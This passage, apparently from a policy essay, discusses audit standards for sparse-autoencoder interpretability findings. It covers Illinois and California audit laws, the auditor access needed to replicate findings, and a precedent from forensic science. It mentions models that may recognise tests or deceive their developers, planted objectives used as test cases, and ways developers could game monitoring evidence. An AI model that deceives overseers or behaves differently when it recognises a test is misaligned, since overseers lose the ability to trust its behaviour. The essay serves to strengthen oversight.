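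Ordering the tests well can save more time. In the worked file, the second label needed no new dictionary and the null control needed one, which took about 12 hours. Running these two first would have shown that "recognises a test" was the wrong label before the developer spent 168 hours on the other fourteen dictionaries.

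## Who could adopt such requirements, and whether it is too early

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to undergo an independent audit every year. California has passed two laws on AI auditors, and six technology companies have promised the White House to work with outside evaluators. Any of these arrangements could include a standard for SAE findings, but the audit clauses in the state laws and the published commitments to the White House currently set no conditions on interpretability evidence.

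### What the rules require now

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act. Because the audit examines the company's compliance and not the model itself, an SAE finding would matter only if the developer relied on it, for example in the risk assessment it must summarize when it releases a new model.

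The Illinois Act does not prescribe an audit method. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and there are none yet for SAE findings. If a standards body published some and auditors came to accept them, they would apply without a change to the law. The Act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer who cited a latent as reassurance after seeing it fail to replicate would find it hard to rely on that exception.

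Under the California law reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants propose which metrics and methods to use, and the law prescribes none. Hiring such an organization is voluntary, but if someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court may treat an audit under an identified standard as relevant, though not conclusive.

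Under the companion law, whose text appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who audits the internal controls that state law requires for an AI system must register from 2029. Registered auditors must describe the basis for any claim that their protocols are accurate, reliable or valid, and every audit report must list material gaps in evidence or access. An auditor whose protocol used SAE latents would therefore have to give some reason for trusting them, but a benchmark score might be enough. The law also bars auditors from evaluating their own work, so an auditor that built a developer's dictionary could not later audit the findings from it. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that Virginia is at an earlier stage and has asked a commission to recommend how to license auditors.

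The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord in September 2026. According to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the companies agreed to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models during training and deployment, and to have an outside auditor or evaluator assess whether that monitoring works. SAE latents are one way to monitor alignment, so the accord could cover them. But it doesn't specify a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and the companies will meet to set standards themselves.

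The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits developers who sign its safety and security chapter to model evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. An SAE finding that a developer offered as an evaluation would presumably have to meet these conditions, but they are too general to establish what counts as the same latent or how many retrainings are enough.

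Standards bodies mostly work at this general level too. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission share an AI committee that has published more than 20 standards, according to the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group that wrote to oppose SB 813. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organizations, are writing standards to support the EU's AI Act, mainly for high-risk systems. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, lists "explainable and interpretable" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. NIST uses "interpretability" to mean that people can understand a system's output in the context of its intended use, which has little to do with latents.

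Evaluator groups have focused on independence and access. AVERI, a nonprofit institute for AI auditing, has proposed assurance levels that rise as auditors get more access to a company. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, has proposed minimum conditions for third-party evaluations.

The quickest route is for developers and auditors to act without waiting for these bodies. A developer can publish replication results next to a finding, and a California auditor can write the tests into the operating procedure that AB 1405 requires. Auditors in Illinois could then point to an existing practice. The companies behind the accord could probably agree on a procedure sooner than ISO could, but they would be writing the rules for their own evidence. In that case, someone outside the companies should at least choose the null controls and the test transcripts.

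### What an outside auditor needs

An auditor can tell from a system card that nobody has replicated a finding, but needs far more access to replicate it.

| Test | Minimum access |
|---|---|
| Second label | Texts with the latent's activation on each token |
| Probe as a baseline | Activations on prompts that the auditor has labelled |
| New seeds, widths and L0 values | Activations from one layer on hundreds of millions of tokens, and the computing time to train on them |
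| Ablation, steering, removal of the error | A way to change activations while the model runs |
| Null control | An untrained copy, or the architecture and the recipe for its starting weights |
| Planted cases | Permission to fine-tune copies of the model |

A full copy of the model's weights would cover most of the items in this table, but developers guard their weights because anyone who obtains them has the model. The practical alternative is a supervised environment, where the auditor's code runs on the developer's computers and the auditor receives only agreed results. The auditor can use its own text for the retrainings, but it needs some of the developer's original text to trace the cause of a failure.

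Under supervision, the developer could connect the auditor to a snapshot of the model different from the released one. The auditor can check for this by sending the same prompts to the released model and comparing next-token probabilities, if the developer makes them available. Close agreement on many unusual prompts makes a substitution hard to hide, though it doesn't prove that the weights are identical.

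The Illinois General Assembly gave auditors access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. It is unclear whether that includes model weights or activations. An auditor could argue that without them, nobody can check a safety claim based on a latent. The developer could answer that a compliance audit needs only the records of the developer's own tests. The Act also lets developers require on-site review and restrict copying and note-taking. A supervised environment would fit within those limits, provided that the auditor may take away the match counts, the group errors and the analysis code, which a second auditor would need to check the first one's work.

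*SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of an earlier draft of the bill, quotes access rules that Anthropic has proposed. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and system cards, have access to the developer's most capable models, and be entitled to reasonable answers to relevant questions. The quoted passage doesn't mention weights, activations or training text. An evaluator with only this access could ask the developer how many retrained dictionaries contained a latent, but couldn't count them itself. The proposal would also bar evaluators from disclosing proprietary details such as a model's architecture or size, so the public review might omit some of the settings used in a replication.

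If auditors can't access the model, AB 1405's rule about gaps is probably the most useful. When a report states that "the auditor did not have the access needed to retrain the dictionary," readers will know that the replication figures are the developer's own.

### Whether rules would come too soon

Lan and colleagues argue that interpretability research needs an auditing system before people rely on it where mistakes have serious consequences. They say many findings go unused in medicine and autonomous systems because the people responsible can't certify them as valid. They propose a platform for continuous review, where researchers would collect replications, critiques and negative results that don't fit in ordinary papers. Practices that prove useful there would become guidelines after experts checked them.

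Their third proposal is to record which arguments each claim depends on. This would help with SAE findings, which often depend on the same tools. When Heap and colleagues cast doubt on automatic label scores, an auditor with such a record could have listed every finding that relied on those scores. None of this requires a fixed pass mark, so the paper supports early disclosure more strongly than early thresholds.

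The Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wrote to the author of SB 813 that AI auditing is still developing, and that officially designating auditors could favour particular methods, benchmarks or approaches before the field has matured. The letter is about AI audits in general, but the concern applies more strongly to SAEs, because researchers still disagree about which designs are stable.

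The same letter criticizes the bill for not requiring applicants to show that someone has independently validated their methods. The two complaints are compatible, since one can want validation and think the state should wait for it. But validation needs data, and developers now have little reason to produce any. Seed studies such as Paulo and Belrose's have covered models with up to 8 billion parameters. Without a reporting rule, regulators in 2030 may know no more about replication in the largest models than they do today.

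*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this an evidence dilemma. Governments that act too soon may entrench ineffective policies, but waiting may leave society exposed to serious risks. The report presents California's earlier transparency law, SB 53, as a partial solution because it makes companies disclose the evidence behind their risk management, which informs later rules. A rule requiring developers to report how many retrained dictionaries contain a latent would similarly provide the figures needed to set a defensible threshold.

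**A rule could remain in force after developers stop using SAEs.** Google DeepMind has lowered the priority of SAE research, and Anthropic has turned to natural language autoencoders (NLAs). A requirement to report decoder cosines would be useless for an NLA, which has no dictionary. A requirement based on the kind of claim being made would last longer. A developer can retrain an NLA with a new seed and compare the descriptions, report how well it reconstructs the activations, run it on an untrained copy of the model, compare it with a probe, and test it on models with planted objectives. Only the tests of width and L0 have no obvious equivalent.

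The details that do depend on the method could sit in an annex with an expiry date. California nearly adopted something similar. The draft that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July 2026 would have created a commission to write audit standards and review them at least once a year. Amendments in August removed the commission and its standards, and the final law requires the agency only to review its criteria "regularly". An expiry date is stronger than a duty to review, because an outdated annex lapses if nobody acts. Two years seems reasonable given how quickly Anthropic changed its methods, although a short period also makes a useful rule more likely to lapse through neglect. Illinois has a modest equivalent. From 2029, its emergency management agency must publish an annual report that includes any recommended changes to the Act.

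**Developers could produce dictionaries that are stable but uninformative.** If a rule required only that features reappear across runs, a developer could pass by freezing the decoder at the same random directions every time. Stability alone should therefore not be enough to pass. The other reporting requirements, such as the distance between runs before training, would expose such a dictionary immediately. Subtler versions may go undetected, which is another reason to let auditors choose some of the tests after the developer has finalized the dictionary.

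**Developers might stop reporting internal evidence.** This is the hardest objection to answer, because none of these laws obliges a company to look inside its models. Suppose that a finding has a chance $p$ of passing the tests. A pass is worth $B$ to the developer, a published failure costs it $L$, and the tests cost $C$. Testing the finding and committing to publish the result is worthwhile only if

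$$pB > C + (1-p)L .$$

With invented values of $p = 0.6$, $B = 10$, $C = 2$ and $L = 5$, the left side is 6 and the right side is 4, so the developer includes the finding. If the loss from a published failure is 12 instead of 5, the right side rises to 6.8 and the developer is better off leaving the finding out. A harsh rule could therefore leave the public with less evidence than no rule.

A standard can reduce $L$ by letting developers publish untested findings in a section marked as exploratory, where a failed replication would not count as a breach. It can also discourage developers from withholding findings by requiring them to list the internal analyses that informed their risk assessment, whether or not they cite the results.

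The rule should also treat warnings and reassurances differently. If a latent suggests that a model is deceiving its developers, the developer should report it at once, even if the finding hasn't been replicated, because suppressing a warning could lead to an unsafe release, whereas a false alarm only requires some extra investigation. The full set of tests would apply only when a developer uses a finding to argue that a model is safe. This answers part of the objection, since the evidence outsiders most need to see wouldn't have to pass the tests first, though it wouldn't help if a developer chose not to look for that evidence.

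On balance, it is too early to set a minimum reappearance rate, because nobody knows what rate to expect in the largest models or how well it predicts that a finding is true. The case for waiting is much weaker for a rule that only requires developers to report how many times a finding reappeared, especially if they can report "no retraining attempted".

### A precedent from forensic science

American courts faced a similar question about methods that compare features, such as fingerprints, bite marks and the marks that a gun leaves on ammunition. In September 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists and engineers who advised President Obama, published *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*. The report argued that before a court relies on a method, studies must have shown that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, and must have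 measured how often it goes wrong. It called this standard "foundational validity" and did not accept experience or professional consensus as a substitute for such studies.

For methods that depend on an examiner's judgment, PCAST wanted black-box studies, in which researchers give many examiners samples whose origin the researchers know and count the wrong answers without asking how the examiners reached them. PCAST found only one suitable study for firearms. Examiners in that study compared 2,178 pairs of cartridge cases from different guns, wrongly declared a match in 22 and called 735 inconclusive. Counting every comparison gives a false-positive rate of 1 in 99. PCAST left out the inconclusive answers, which gives 22 in 1,443, or about 1 in 66, and calculated that the true rate could be as high as 1 in 46. The error rate depended partly on whether inconclusive answers were counted, much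 as results for latents depend partly on the matching rule.

PCAST concluded that a single study was not enough to establish the validity of firearms analysis. Fingerprint analysis met its standard, but with error rates that might be as high as 1 in 306 according to one study and 1 in 18 according to another. Bite-mark analysis fell far short of the standard.

Attorney General Loretta Lynch said the Justice Department would not adopt the report's recommendations on admissibility, and most courts continued to admit firearms evidence. Some judges, however, limited what examiners could claim. In 2019 a court in Washington, D.C., allowed an examiner to say only that a gun could not be excluded as the source of a cartridge case. In 2023 Maryland's highest court ruled that a trial judge should not have let an examiner testify without qualification that bullets came from a particular gun.

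Research also followed, including a larger study that the FBI and Ames Laboratory published in 2023. Its 173 examiners had false-positive rates of about 0.7% for bullets and 0.9% for cartridge cases. Critics still dispute how such studies should treat inconclusive answers.

This history gives some support to both sides of the dispute over SAEs. The demand for error rates encouraged better studies and gave judges a reason to narrow claims without excluding the evidence. An auditor does much the same by accepting "a reproducible signal that a prompt looks contrived" but rejecting "awareness of being tested". But PCAST had no power to enforce its recommendations, and the institutions that relied on the methods largely kept using them. A standard for SAE findings might have a better chance of being followed, since few decisions depend on such findings so far.

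A researcher can fire two cartridges from one gun and a third from another, and then knows for certain which ones match. Nobody can prepare a language model's features in this way, which limits the comparison. Retraining can meet PCAST's demands for repeatability and reproducibility, but not its demand for accuracy, which requires known answers.

How much this matters depends on the claim. If the claim is that a latent identifies contrived prompts, the auditor can write contrived and ordinary prompts and measure an error rate, much as PCAST intended. If the claim is that a trained-in objective is present, the auditor can use models with planted objectives as known cases. If the claim is that the model recognises a test without mentioning it, the auditor knows which prompts are tests but not which ones the model recognised. An error rate for the first kind of claim is not evidence of how often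 the third kind is wrong.

In court, a defence lawyer can also challenge forensic evidence by questioning the examiner, hiring a second examiner and demanding the error rate. No one has this role for a developer's safety report unless an audit rule appoints someone and gives them enough access to repeat the analysis.
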